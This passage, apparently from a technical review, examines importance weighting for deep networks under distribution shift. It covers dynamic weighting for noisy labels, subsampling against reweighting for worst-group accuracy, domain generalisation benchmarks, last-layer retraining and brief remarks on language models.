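The alternative is to let the classifier supply the features. A trained network turns an image into a few dozen or a few hundred numbers in its last hidden layer, and a kernel can compare those much more sensibly than pixels. Fang and colleagues prove that this leaves the weights unchanged under some conditions. Suppose a transformation maps each example to $z$, and that it is fixed, free of randomness and invertible. The probability in a small region around an example is then the same before and after the transformation, for the training and the test distribution alike:

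$$p_{tr}(x,y)\,dx = p_{tr}(z)\,dz, \qquad p_{te}(x,y)\,dx = p_{te}(z)\,dz$$

Dividing the second equation by the first gives $p_{te}(x,y)/p_{tr}(x,y) = p_{te}(z)/p_{tr}(z)$.

Invertibility is the condition that is hard to meet. Suppose input $a$ makes up 40% of the training data and 10% of the test data, while input $b$ makes up 10% of the training data and 40% of the test data. Their weights are 0.25 and 4. If the features are identical for $a$ and $b$, the merged input makes up half of both data sets and gets a weight of 1, so the estimate misses the shift. A network's hidden layer can be invertible only if the images vary in a limited number of ways and the features capture all of them. Fang and colleagues conclude that the network must already be a reasonably good classifier.

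Training a good classifier under distribution shift requires the weights, but estimating the weights requires a good classifier. A simple shortcut, called static importance weighting, is to train a first network without weights, use its features to estimate the weights once, and then train a second network with those weights. However, the first network learns only from the training distribution, so its features may be biased towards that distribution.

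### Dynamic importance weighting, one batch at a time

Their remedy, dynamic importance weighting, estimates the weights and trains the classifier in alternation. It needs a small labelled sample from the test distribution, which they call validation data. All weights start at 1, and the network trains for an epoch or so without weighting. After that, every training step does the following:

1. Take a batch of training examples and a batch of validation examples, and run both through the current network.
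2. Represent each example either by its hidden-layer output or by its current loss.
3. Use kernel mean matching to find weights that make the training batch resemble the validation batch in this representation.
4. Multiply the training losses by these weights and update the network, treating the weights as constants.

The next batch goes through the updated network, so the weights and the features can improve together.

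The hidden-layer version has to handle the labels separately, because the features describe only the image. It splits both batches by class, matches the images within each class, and multiplies the resulting weights by the ratio of the class's test frequency to its training frequency. With 100 classes, a batch of 256 images has only two or three images per class, which is too few to match.

The loss version avoids the split, since the loss already depends on the label. It also needs only weights that make the weighted training loss match the validation loss for the current network, whereas the true ratio would be right for every possible function. Many sets of weights meet this looser requirement, and a set that works now may be useless a few steps later, so the method computes a new one for each batch.

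Suppose two of five training images are mislabelled, and the network has learned the general pattern but has not yet memorised individual images. The three correctly labelled images each have a loss of about 0.2, and the two mislabelled ones each have a loss of about 4. The validation images are all correctly labelled, so their losses are also about 0.2. With a narrow kernel, the similarity is 1 between losses in the same cluster and 0 between losses in different clusters. Kernel mean matching then gives the low-loss cluster a total weight of 5 and the high-loss cluster 0, so each correctly labelled image gets a weight of 1.67 and each mislabelled one gets 0.

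### Results with wrong labels

Fang and colleagues tested the method mainly on label noise. They took the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and moved 40% of the labels to one of the other nine classes at random, which they call symmetric noise. The validation data were 1,000 images with correct labels, and the classifier was a 32-layer residual network. They averaged the test accuracy over five runs:

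| Training method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| The 1,000 clean images alone | 45.6% |
| All images, no weights | 69.6% |
| Classical weighting (matching raw pixels) | 44.3% |
| Static weighting, hidden features | 65.6% |
| Static weighting, loss values | 76.4% |
| Dynamic weighting, hidden features | 77.5% |
| Dynamic weighting, loss values | 80.4% |

Classical weighting scored 25 points lower than no weighting, and about the same as training on the clean images alone. The same was true on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, where classical weighting scored 10.6%, training on the clean images alone scored 10.8%, and unweighted training scored 46.3%. One possible reason is that the training set also contained the clean images. In raw pixels, each clean image is far more similar to its own copy than to any other picture, so the matching may have concentrated the weight on those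 1,000 copies.

The table supports the claim that raw pixels are a poor basis for estimating weights, but the evidence for the circular dependency is weaker. Replacing pixels with the loss values of a fixed, pretrained network gained 32 points, and making the method dynamic gained only four more. Fang and colleagues also tested a version that computed new weights for every batch but took the representation from the fixed network. With loss values it scored 75.3%, so the improvement to 80.4% came from using the network in training, as their theory suggests. With hidden features it scored 78.2%, slightly more than the fully dynamic version, so in that case the biased features did not visibly reduce accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothes, static weighting with loss values did about as well as the dynamic method at the same noise level (88.7% and 88.3%).

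Their CIFAR-10 networks also had a strong L2 penalty (0.05 under symmetric noise, compared with the usual 0.0001), so these experiments don't show how well the method would work in a network free to fit all its training data.

### Perfect weights under label shift

If bad estimates were the only problem, using the true weights would solve it. Fang and colleagues included the true weights in an experiment on label shift, where they can be calculated from the class counts. They trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST with 4,000 images in each of eight classes and 40 images each of bags and ankle boots. The test set had equal numbers of all ten classes, so the true weights were 0.802 for the common classes and 80.2 for the rare ones. A second version had 20 images in each rare class, which raised the weight for those classes to 160.2. The validation set had ten images per class.

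| Training method | 100:1 imbalance | 200:1 imbalance |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 83.5% | 79.1% |
| Random weights | 83.1% | 79.4% |
| Classical weighting | 83.5% | 80.3% |
| Dynamic weighting | 84.0% | 81.4% |
| True weights | 83.3% | 80.2% |

The standard deviations over five runs are between 1 and 2.2 points, so most of the differences in the table could be due to chance. Even the true weights, which perfect estimation would give, helped little in this experiment. They did no better than no weights at 100:1 and were about one point ahead at 200:1.

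The accuracy of the weights also had little to do with the accuracy of the classifier. At 100:1, the root-mean-square distance from the true weights was 10.2 for classical weighting and 3.2 for the dynamic method. The classifier trained with classical weights did as well as the one trained with the true weights, and the dynamic method did slightly better than both. The smaller distance confirms, as Fang and colleagues say, that their method recovers the right weights, but the classifier results suggest that errors in the weights were not what limited performance. The L2 penalty was only 0.00001, and with a penalty that weak, the theory of separable data predicts that fixed positive weights will have little lasting effect.

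### Why wrong labels are the favourable case

The true weights probably explain the difference between the two experiments. With 40% symmetric noise, a correctly labelled image is 0.6 times as common in the training data as in clean data, so its weight is $1/0.6 = 1.67$. A mislabelled image never occurs in clean data, so its weight is 0. Under label shift, every weight is positive and its effect can fade, but the network never has to fit an example whose weight is 0.

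This is an interpretation that Fang and colleagues did not test directly, but several findings support it. In the final epoch, their method gave low weights to mislabelled images and high weights to the others, and their networks predicted the true labels of the mislabelled images far more often than the assigned false labels. *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (2018), which describes an earlier method that also uses a clean sample, reports that most images with noisy labels ended up with a weight of zero.

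There is also a proof for methods of this earlier type. They treat the weights as adjustable numbers and change each one in the direction that would lower the loss on the clean sample after the network's next update. Zhang, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels*, analysed this procedure for very wide networks with two classes and squared loss. The network's outputs start at zero, so the first change in the weight of example $i$ is proportional to

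$$y_i \sum_j K(x_i, x_j)\, y_j$$

where the sum runs over the clean examples and $K$ measures how similar two inputs look to the network. The weight rises if the example's label agrees with the labels of similar clean examples, and falls if it disagrees.

Zhang and colleagues prove that training then goes through three phases. First, the weights of all mislabelled examples fall to exactly 0 and those of all correctly labelled ones rise to 1. This takes less time if the clean sample is larger or the classes are easier to tell apart. Second, the weights stay at those values while the network fits the clean sample. Third, once the loss on the clean sample is close to zero, it no longer provides a usable signal, and the mislabelled examples may get positive weights again. In an experiment with handwritten digits, the weights of mislabelled examples rose slightly above zero late in training, which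 can let the network start memorising wrong labels.

The proof explains how weighting can fall outside the theorem of Zhai and colleagues, which covers only weights that converge to positive values. But the guarantee is narrow. It assumes that the network always treats inputs of the same class as similar and inputs of different classes as dissimilar, or a slightly relaxed version of this. It also covers a different algorithm from dynamic importance weighting.

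Label noise is favourable for a second reason, which has nothing to do with estimating weights. Under 40% symmetric noise, the true label is still by far the most common one for any kind of image, at 60% against about 4% for each wrong label. A network can therefore do well simply by not memorising the exceptions, and anything that hinders memorising will help. Experiments with random weights suggest that much of the gain comes from this. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators*, drew weights from a normal distribution and set the negative ones to zero, which drops many examples regardless of their labels. With an 18-layer residual network for the CIFAR sets, a small convolutional network for Fashion-MNIST, and 40% symmetric noise, they got these accuracies:

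| Weights | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 38.7% | 62.9% |
| Random | 82.7% | 53.6% | 73.5% |
| Dynamic, 2020 method | 85.4% | 61.4% | 89.6% |

Random weights contain no information about which labels are wrong, yet they produced nearly nine tenths of the dynamic method's gain on CIFAR-10, two thirds on CIFAR-100 and two fifths on Fashion-MNIST. At most, the rest of the gain came from estimating the weights well, and on CIFAR-10 that is under three points. The L2 penalty on CIFAR-10 was 0.0001 this time, so the dynamic method works without a very strong penalty.

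### Estimated weights under covariate shift

Estimated weights have also helped networks when every label was correct. In their 2021 review, Lu and colleagues rotated the images in Fashion-MNIST and in Kuzushiji-MNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters. Under the strongest shift, they rotated the training images by 45 degrees on average and the test images by 135. Rotating an image doesn't change its label, so this is covariate shift.

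Their method trains two small convolutional networks in turn, one that outputs weights and one that classifies. Both minimise a single upper bound on the test loss, which should keep errors in the weights from passing unchecked into the classifier. To give the weight network useful features, they first trained it to tell training images from test images and then froze its early layers. Under the strongest shift:

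| Training method | Fashion-MNIST | Kuzushiji-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 60.1% | 51.2% |
| Weights raised to a power below 1 | 65.7% | 58.8% |
| Relative weights, which have an upper limit | 66.7% | 60.1% |
| Weights and classifier trained together | 69.2% | 62.7% |

The gains of 6 to 12 points are several times the standard deviations, which are all below 1 point. So one can estimate useful weights for simple images, even without test labels.

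The true weights in this experiment are extreme. If $u$ is the angle divided by 180 degrees, the formulas for the two distributions give a weight of $(u/(1-u))^4$, which is 1/81 at 45 degrees and 81 at 135 degrees. About 94% of the training images have a weight below 1, and the second moment of the weights is infinite, so Cortes and colleagues' guarantees don't hold. That may be why the tempered weights and the joint method were needed. The experiment also resembles label noise in one respect, since the weights nearly remove a large part of the training set.

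### Test images unlike any in training

No weight can make up for test examples of a kind that the training data lack. Fang and colleagues (2023) extend the dynamic method to this case by putting some of the validation data into training. They split the test distribution into a part that the training data cover, with share $\alpha$, and a part that they don't, and write the test loss as

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{tr}[w(x,y)\,\ell(f(x),y)] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{new}[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

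where $w$ is now the weight for the covered part only. The first term is ordinary importance weighting. The second is a plain average over the new kind of example, and the validation data are the only source of these.

The method finds the new examples by training a network briefly on the training data and taking its hidden features. A one-class support vector machine learns the region where the training examples' features lie, then marks each validation example as inside or outside it. The share of validation examples inside is the estimate of $\alpha$.

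One test was to classify digits as odd or even. The training images showed only the digits 0 to 3, the test images showed all ten, and the validation data contained two images of each digit. The method placed 8 of the 20 validation images inside the training region, so it estimated $\alpha$ correctly as 0.4. The other 12 images were added to the training set and together accounted for 60% of the objective. Accuracy was 80.5% with the 2020 method and 95.2% with the extension. In a second test, where the training digits were all red and the test digits were red, green or blue, accuracy was 39.5% and 93.9%.

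These gains come more from the extra training examples than from weighting. In both tests, the covered examples should all get the same weight, so the weights have nothing to correct. Training first on the training set and then on the validation images, a simpler use of the same validation data, already gave 88.3% and 80.4%.

The gain was smaller on more varied pictures. Fang and colleagues (2023) grouped the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 broad ones, such as "fish", and trained on two of the five kinds within each. The extension raised accuracy from 55.8% to 59.7%, while a competing method that pulls together the features of images in the same class scored 60.9%. The competing method did worse than the extension when they added label noise or class imbalance. With an imbalance of 100 to 1, it scored 34.8% and the extension scored 40.3%.

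Errors in the split do the most harm when new examples are mistaken for covered ones. On the odd-and-even task with 20% of the labels wrong, misplacing 70% of the new examples lowered accuracy from 94.6% to 86.8%, but misplacing 70% of the covered ones lowered it by only about one point.

### A faster version, tested on ImageNet

The 2020 method is slow because it solves an optimisation problem for every batch, which usually requires moving data between the GPU and CPU. On ImageNet-1K, which has 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, one epoch took 5.7 hours, compared with 12 minutes without weights. A full run of 300 epochs would have taken 71 days.

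Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that solving each problem exactly is wasted effort, because the network changes immediately afterwards. Their accelerated version starts from the last weights it computed, takes a single gradient step towards a better match, and moves the result back within the constraints, such as having no negative weights. This cut an epoch on ImageNet to about 16 minutes. Users can also replace kernel mean matching with other ways of comparing distributions, including those used in KLIEP and least-squares importance fitting.

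With 40% symmetric noise on ImageNet and 20,000 clean images, accuracy rose from 57.7% without weights to between 63.3% and 65.9%, depending on the comparison used, with the KLIEP-based version performing best. Training on the clean images alone gave 11.6%. This is the largest test of estimated weights in this line of work, and a gain of eight points over three runs is far more than chance would explain. However, the test did not include random weights, so we cannot tell how much of the gain comes from identifying the wrong labels.

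Fang and colleagues (2026) also tested label shift by training on Fashion-MNIST with half of the classes reduced by a factor of 50 or 100. The accelerated and original methods scored about the same, roughly 77% to 78% at a factor of 50 and 73% to 74% at a factor of 100, and both beat training on the 100 clean images alone. But the comparison has a similar gap. It includes neither unweighted training nor the true weights, so it doesn't test the 2020 finding that true weights made little difference.

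### The need for a clean sample

All the dynamic methods depend on labelled examples from the test distribution. Fang and colleagues point out that without such examples, the data aren't enough to determine how labels were corrupted. When wrong labels are the only problem, the test sample can be small. With 40% noise on CIFAR-10, the KLIEP version of the accelerated method scored 87.1% with 1,000 clean images and 86.1% with ten. But with the same reduction, the 2020 method fell from 85.4% to 61.0%, below unweighted training.

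The sample must represent the test distribution faithfully. Fang and colleagues (2023) list this as a limitation of their extension, along with the need for more than a handful of examples. They also warn that using the same examples for training and for estimating the weights may cause overfitting that is hard to notice. A team that can collect a faithful labelled sample can also use it to tune a penalty or decide when to stop training.

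Some researchers have tried to relax the requirement. Before the debate about deep networks, *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (2014) had already derived weights for mislabelled data from the rates at which labels flip and the probability of each noisy label given the input. The method is reliable only if both estimates are accurate. *Do We Really Need Gold Samples for Sample Weighting Under Label Noise?* (2021) argues that a sample with wrong labels can guide the weights just as well as a clean one if the loss computed on it is robust to label noise, as mean absolute error is. Both methods are specific to label noise.

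Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift*, use no individual labels. Their method learns from two sets of unlabelled examples with different, known shares of positive cases, and it makes no assumption about the kind of shift. It still needs a few such examples from the test distribution, because unlabelled data without known shares is generally not enough to identify which kind of shift has occurred. *Importance Weighting Can Help Large Language Models Self-Improve* (2024) builds on results from dynamic weighting to estimate how far the examples that a language model generated for its own training have shifted.

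## Does weighting help on realistic tasks?

A larger network usually makes fewer mistakes on average, but if it is trained with importance weights, it can make more mistakes on the rare groups that the weights should protect. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) measured this on CelebA and Waterbirds, the celebrity and bird photographs from the regularisation experiments.

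### Larger models, worse rare groups

For CelebA, they trained ten-layer residual networks of different widths, where the width sets how many filters each layer has. For Waterbirds, they ran the images through a fixed, pretrained network, turned its output into between 1 and 10,000 random features, and fitted a logistic regression to those features without any penalty. Each group's weight was one over its share of the training data. Worst-group accuracies:

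| Model | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, narrowest network | 87.6% | 74.4% |
| CelebA, networks that fit every image | 100% | below 40% |
| Waterbirds, 90 random features | 82.3% | 73.4% |
| Waterbirds, models that fit every image | 100% | at most 57.6% |

With weighting, average test accuracy rose with model size on both data sets, but worst-group accuracy was highest for a model too small to fit all the training images. Without weighting, worst-group accuracy was poor at every size, so weighting helped small models a great deal, and most of that benefit disappeared as the models grew. The largest networks classified every blond man in the CelebA training set correctly but misclassified most of the blond men in the test set. A stronger L2 penalty raised the worst-group accuracy of large models and lowered their average accuracy somewhat, but it had little effect on small models.

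Real photographs differ in many ways at once, so Sagawa and colleagues (2020) also built artificial data with 3,000 examples, 90% of them in majority groups. Each example had 100 very noisy numbers that depended on the label and 100 much cleaner ones that depended on a misleading attribute, like the background behind a bird. The best small model reached 71.5% accuracy on the worst group, while the largest, overparameterised models levelled off at about 45%. Larger models did better on the worst group if the researchers removed the misleading signal, made the groups equal in size, or made the misleading signal much noisier than the true one.

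### Memorising as few examples as possible

Sagawa and colleagues (2020) explain the pattern by counting how many examples a model must memorise. A model that relies on the background fits the majority easily and has to memorise only the exceptions, such as waterbirds on land. A model that relies on the bird itself, which is harder to recognise, has to memorise the unclear images in every group. When exceptions are rare, relying on the background requires less memorising.

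In their linear version of the problem, each example has one number for the true signal, one for the misleading attribute, and a very large number of noise features. The noise is practically unique to each example, so a model can use it to raise the margin of one training example without affecting any other prediction. The max-margin classifier is the one with the smallest parameters that gives every example a margin of at least 1. If the signal and the misleading attribute leave an example short of that margin, using noise to make up the difference adds the square of the shortfall, times a constant, to the squared size of the parameters.

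Suppose the misleading attribute has no noise, the true signal has a mean of ±1 and a variance of 1, and a share $q$ of the examples are exceptions. A classifier that uses only the attribute, with parameter $a$, gives ordinary examples a margin of $a$ and exceptions a margin of $-a$. The average squared shortfall is

$$(1-q)(1-a)^2 + q(1+a)^2$$

which is lowest at $a = 1-2q$, where it equals $4q(1-q)$. For a classifier that uses only the true signal, the lowest average squared shortfall is about 0.46, whatever $q$ is. (This leaves out the size of the one parameter in use, which is negligible when there are many examples.)

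| Share of exceptions | Cost of using the shortcut | Cost of using the true signal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| 10% | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| 5% | 0.19 | 0.46 |

When exceptions make up less than about 13% of the data, relying on the shortcut takes a smaller weight norm. The actual max-margin classifier can mix the two signals, so it shifts gradually from one to the other as the share of exceptions changes. The calculation doesn't involve the importance weights.

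Sagawa and colleagues (2020) prove a version of this for extreme cases, with at least 2,000 majority examples for each minority one and a nearly noiseless shortcut. With enough noise features, the max-margin classifier misclassifies at least two thirds of some group. A weighted model without noise features cannot memorise, and it misclassifies less than a quarter of each group.

### Why discarding data can beat weighting

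Subsampling the groups to equal size raises the share of exceptions to 50%, the top row of the table, where the true signal takes less than half as much to use as the shortcut does. This leaves only 3.4% of the training images on CelebA and 4.6% on Waterbirds. After subsampling, larger models did better both on the worst group and on average. A large network trained on the subsampled CelebA images reached 84.9% on the worst group, against 74.4% for the best weighted network trained on the full set. Their average accuracy was about the same (88.9% and 88.7%).

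*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) gives a second reason, which applies even without a misleading feature. A max-margin boundary lies halfway between the nearest points of the two classes, and a class with more examples usually has more extreme ones. For example, a single feature might follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 in each class, centred at −3.5 for the common class and +3.5 for the rare class. The highest of 10,000 common examples lies on average 3.85 above their centre, at 0.35, and the lowest of 100 rare examples lies on average 2.51 below theirs, at 0.99. The boundary halfway between these points, at 0.67, gets 0.23% of the rare class wrong, compared with 0.023% for a boundary at 0.

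Weighting cannot move this boundary because only the two extreme points determine it. On average, randomly discarding 9,900 common examples brings the common class's most extreme point back to −0.99 and the boundary back to 0.

The argument depends on the shape of the distribution. If a class has hard edges, as a uniform distribution does, extra examples fill in the interior and barely extend its range, so subsampling gains nothing. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove both results for imbalanced classes and imbalanced groups. They also plotted the main feature that a trained network computes for Waterbirds and found tails in every group, which fits the case where subsampling helps. Their theory makes the artificial assumption that the classes move further apart as the data grow, since otherwise they would eventually overlap.

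When classes are imbalanced, one can also shift the boundary after training, without discarding any data. Mor and Carmon found that this beat subsampling in their model. Chaudhuri and colleagues show that imbalanced groups change the classifier's direction so that it relies partly on the background, and shifting the boundary does not fix this.

### Weighting and resampling in small batches

Oversampling, which repeats rare examples instead of discarding common ones, has the same effect as weighting on average over many batches, but the two train differently. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) explains the difference using a model with a single parameter $\theta$.

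Group 1 makes up 40% of the population and has its lowest loss at $\theta=-1$. Group 2 makes up the other 60% and has its lowest loss at $\theta=1$, so the best $\theta$ for the whole population is 1. The training data are 90% group 1 and 10% group 2, so each group 2 example has a weight of 0.6/0.1 = 6. Near $\theta=1$, only group 2 produces a gradient, which equals the distance from 1.

Now train on one example at a time with a learning rate of 0.5. Under weighting, nine steps in ten change nothing. The tenth multiplies the distance by $1-6\times0.5=-2$, so $\theta$ overshoots and ends up twice as far away on the other side. Under resampling, which draws group 2 with probability 0.6 and uses no weights, six steps in ten halve the distance. After one step the expected squared distance is

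- under weighting, $0.9\times 1+0.1\times 4=1.3$ times what it was;
- under resampling, $0.4\times 1+0.6\times 0.25=0.55$ times what it was.

Resampling and weighting take the same average step, but weighting pushes $\theta$ away from the right answer, and in simulations $\theta$ ended up at −1. The squared distance to the right answer stops shrinking at a learning rate of 2 under resampling and $2/w$ under weighting, where $w$ is the weight of the rare group. With a weight of 100, the largest stable learning rate for weighting is a hundredth of the one for resampling. Larger batches average out some of the noise in the steps.

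An and colleagues then compared the methods on real data. They trained a small network for five epochs to predict which of a bank's customers would open a term deposit; 4,640 did and 36,548 did not. They measured the chance that the network ranks a random "yes" above a random "no", which was 0.928 without weights, 0.931 with weights and 0.952 with oversampling. In a house-price task with two groups of very different size, weighting lowered the squared error by 10% to 13% and oversampling by 23%. They report no worst-group figures, and both networks were small. They chose oversampling because they expected subsampling to waste useful information, but the experiments on CelebA and Waterbirds support subsampling.

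The two findings are compatible. Oversampling avoids the noise that large weights cause, but like weighting, it should lose its benefit if the network trains long enough. Subsampling should keep its benefit.

### Four benchmarks with the same tuning budget

Idrissi and colleagues compared the methods more evenly, with the same search over settings for each. They ran every combination of settings five times and chose the settings and the stopping epoch by worst-group accuracy on validation data. Because they weighted the groups through sampling and left the loss alone, they avoided the instability that An and colleagues describe. Worst-group test accuracies, in per cent, with standard deviations between 0.7 and 3.7:

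| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average | Average, weak regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 | 64.1 |
| Groups weighted | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 | 66.4 |
| Groups subsampled | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 | 77.3 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 | 70.2 |
| Classes subsampled | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 | 61.1 |

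MultiNLI is the sentence-pair task and CivilComments is the set of online comments from the regularisation experiments. The last column includes only runs with an L2 penalty of 0.0001 and no early stopping.

Tuning alone produces much of the improvement that people credit to weighting, most clearly on Waterbirds. In the 2019 experiments of Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, group weighting raised worst-group accuracy there by 24 points. With the larger hyperparameter search, unweighted training reached 85.5%, and weighting added only two points. Weighting still added almost 11 points on CivilComments and about five on CelebA.

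In the last column, weighting's lead over unweighted training shrinks from 4.9 points to 2.3, roughly as the theory of separable data predicts. The lead from subsampling the groups grows from 5.3 points to 13.2. Subsampling also takes only 5 minutes per epoch, against 33 for weighting, because it uses so little data.

Subsampling to balance only the classes gave lower worst-group accuracy on average than no balancing, and on CivilComments it was ten points lower. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that a random draw from a large class can miss its smallest group almost entirely. Balancing helps the worst group only if it balances the groups that matter, and people often don't know which groups those are.

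### Data from places the model has never seen

In all the benchmarks above, every group in the test data also occurs in training. Many practical failures happen instead when a model meets data from a new source, as when a hospital buys a model trained on scans from other hospitals, or a camera trap goes up in a new forest. Researchers call learning for such cases domain generalisation, where a domain is one source of data, such as a single hospital. The coverage condition that the weighting identity needs may not hold here.

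People have still tried robust training on these problems. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, tested nine methods on seven collections of images, each time training on all domains but one and testing on the one left out. Group DRO was among the nine, with domains as the groups. They repeated the whole study three times, which took 45,900 trained networks. Average accuracy on the unseen domain depended on how they chose the settings:

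| Data used to choose the settings | Unweighted | Group DRO | Best of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training domains | 67.0% | 65.5% | 67.2% |
| One training domain at a time | 63.8% | 61.8% | 64.7% |
| Images from the test domain | 68.9% | 68.4% | 69.4% |

No method beat unweighted training by more than a point on average. Most of group DRO's shortfall in the first row comes from one large dataset, DomainNet, where it scored 33.7% and unweighted training scored 41.2%. Choosing settings with images from the test domain, which nobody has in practice, raised the accuracy of unweighted training by about two points, more than any change of method did.

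The unweighted networks also beat the best published results on four standard collections. On Office-Home, which contains photographs and drawings of everyday objects, they reached 67.5% accuracy, compared with the earlier record of 65.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to a larger network, strong random changes to the training images and careful tuning. They add that the other methods might improve in the same way, and that their results don't refute earlier work. But many earlier gains probably came from comparing a new method with a weak baseline. *ERM++* (2023) improved the baseline with more tuning, and its unweighted training beat all recent methods on the same test collection.

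Results on benchmarks made from real deployments are similar. *WILDS* (2020) assembled ten data sets, including photographs from more than 200 camera traps, tissue samples from five hospitals and satellite images taken in different years. Five test only on new domains, four combine new domains with changes in the proportions of known groups, and CivilComments involves only known groups. Zhai and colleagues cite this benchmark and the study by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz to support their claim that weighting and robust training rarely improve on unweighted training in real applications. CivilComments was the exception in *WILDS*, and Idrissi and colleagues also found the largest gain from weighting on that data set.

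The negative results mix two problems. Weights would fail on new domains even for a linear model, so results there are weak evidence about whether deep networks ignore their weights. Better evidence comes from data sets like CelebA and CivilComments, where the same groups appear in training and testing.

### Retraining only the last layer

Large pretrained networks make a cheaper correction possible. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson showed in 2022 that one can fine-tune a network in the ordinary way, freeze everything except the last layer, and then refit that layer on data with equal groups. Chaudhuri and colleagues used this method in their own experiments. They fine-tuned ResNet50 and compared the result with a retrained last layer:

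| Data set and last layer | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, unweighted | 89% | 63% |
| Waterbirds, retrained on balanced groups | 93% | 88% |
| CelebA, unweighted | 95% | 36% |
| CelebA, retrained on balanced groups | 91% | 83% |

The worst group gained 25 points on one data set and 47 on the other, with no change to the features. The unweighted network must therefore already have computed features that distinguish a waterbird from a landbird on the wrong background, but its last layer relied too much on the background. Compressing the 2,048 features to the four most important combinations changed the worst-group figures by at most four points. The experiment doesn't compare subsampling with weighting, so it measures the value of balanced data and a fresh last layer, not of discarding examples.

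The last layer of a network is a linear model, like those that importance weighting was applied to in the 2000s. It may have thousands of parameters, but most of the variation in the features lies along a few directions. If the network wasn't trained on the retraining data, its features usually don't separate the classes perfectly, so the importance weights still affect the result. Retraining on the original training images would be less promising, because a network that has fitted them all has made their classes separable.

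By the formula of Stromberg and colleagues, 90-to-10 classes need a weight of 17 instead of 9 when there is one parameter for every ten examples. Their equations also give the error rates. With normally distributed features and class centres two standard deviations from the origin:

| Last layer, one parameter per ten examples | Error on the rare class | Error on the common class |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 20.7% | 0.2% |
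| Weight of 9 | 5.1% | 3.4% |
| Weight of 17 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Subsampling to equal classes | 9.1% | 9.1% |

Weighting has a clear effect and beats subsampling by a wide margin. This reverses the network-level ranking because the last layer can't memorise the data, so discarding examples only loses information. With 100 examples per parameter, the two methods are almost level, at 2.5% and 2.6%.

The larger weight equalises the errors almost entirely by raising the common class's error. The rare class's error stays close to 5% for any weight between 9 and 17, because a larger weight makes the fit depend on fewer examples and adds noise. Stromberg and colleagues prove that the equalising weight gives the lowest worst-class error, but their proof assumes that more weight always helps the rare class. In this example, that assumption fails before the weight reaches 17.

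Their tests on images did show a gain when data were very scarce. They fine-tuned a 34-layer residual network, retrained its last layer on small samples of held-out images, and repeated each run with ten different samples. To count parameters, they used the number of feature combinations that capture 99% of the variation, which was three for CelebA and two for CIFAR-10. The formula then gives these weights for the rare class:

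| Task | Retraining images | Classical weight | Adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight hair in CelebA (21% of images) | 20 | 3.8 | 5.3 |
| Planes against trucks in CIFAR-10 (9% planes) | 20 | 10.1 | 21.5 |
| Planes against trucks in CIFAR-10 (9% planes) | 90 | 10.1 | 11.4 |

With 20 images, the adjusted weight gave better worst-class accuracy than the classical one on both tasks, but a sample of 20 contains only one or two planes, and the results varied a lot. The two weights converged as the sample grew. With 1,000 CelebA images, the classical weight was still not the best, and Stromberg and colleagues suspect this is due to a small difference between the held-out and test images. They acknowledge that counting the parameters this way is a rule of thumb. With all 512 features of such a network, the formula would imply that no weight can balance a sample of 1,000 images.

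### Language models

Idrissi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, which Byrd and Lipton had also tested, on the two text tasks among their four benchmarks. Weighting the groups raised worst-group accuracy by 10.7 points on CivilComments but by only 2 on MultiNLI, where group DRO gained more than 10. They suspect that MultiNLI differs because its shortcut is weak. Words like "never" occur in only about 7% of the sentence pairs, so a model has to learn other signals anyway. Weighting the groups equally then corrects a small problem but makes training rely on a few thousand examples. Group DRO can correct less because it adjusts its weights to the losses.

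These models did not need to fit their training data completely. The best weighted run stopped after two of a maximum seven epochs on MultiNLI and three on CivilComments, both with the smallest learning rate available. The networks could have memorised the rare examples, and across all four benchmarks some runs reached 100% accuracy on the worst training group. But in Byrd and Lipton's tests, extreme weights took 100 epochs or more to stop affecting BERT, far longer than the best weighted runs on text lasted.

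Models that generate text are even less likely to fit all their training data. Many openings in the data continue in different ways, so a model that predicts the next word cannot bring its loss close to zero unless it memorises each text. Suppose half of the training texts continue an opening one way and half another way. Unweighted training moves the model towards a probability of 1/2 for each continuation. If the first kind of text has a weight of 8 and the second a weight of 1, the loss is lowest at probabilities of 8/9 and 1/9, and longer training only brings the model closer to those values.

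Alignment, which fine-tunes a language model to follow human preferences, comes closer to the separable case. One common approach trains the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the one people preferred labeled, and applies a logistic loss to the difference between the two scores, which serves as the margin. Importance weights are a natural correction when the prompts in deployment differ from those in the training set, for example when a hospital uses a model aligned on general questions. Fang and colleagues (2026) mention an extension of dynamic weighting to language-model alignment and point out that it has the same slow weight estimation as the 2020 method.

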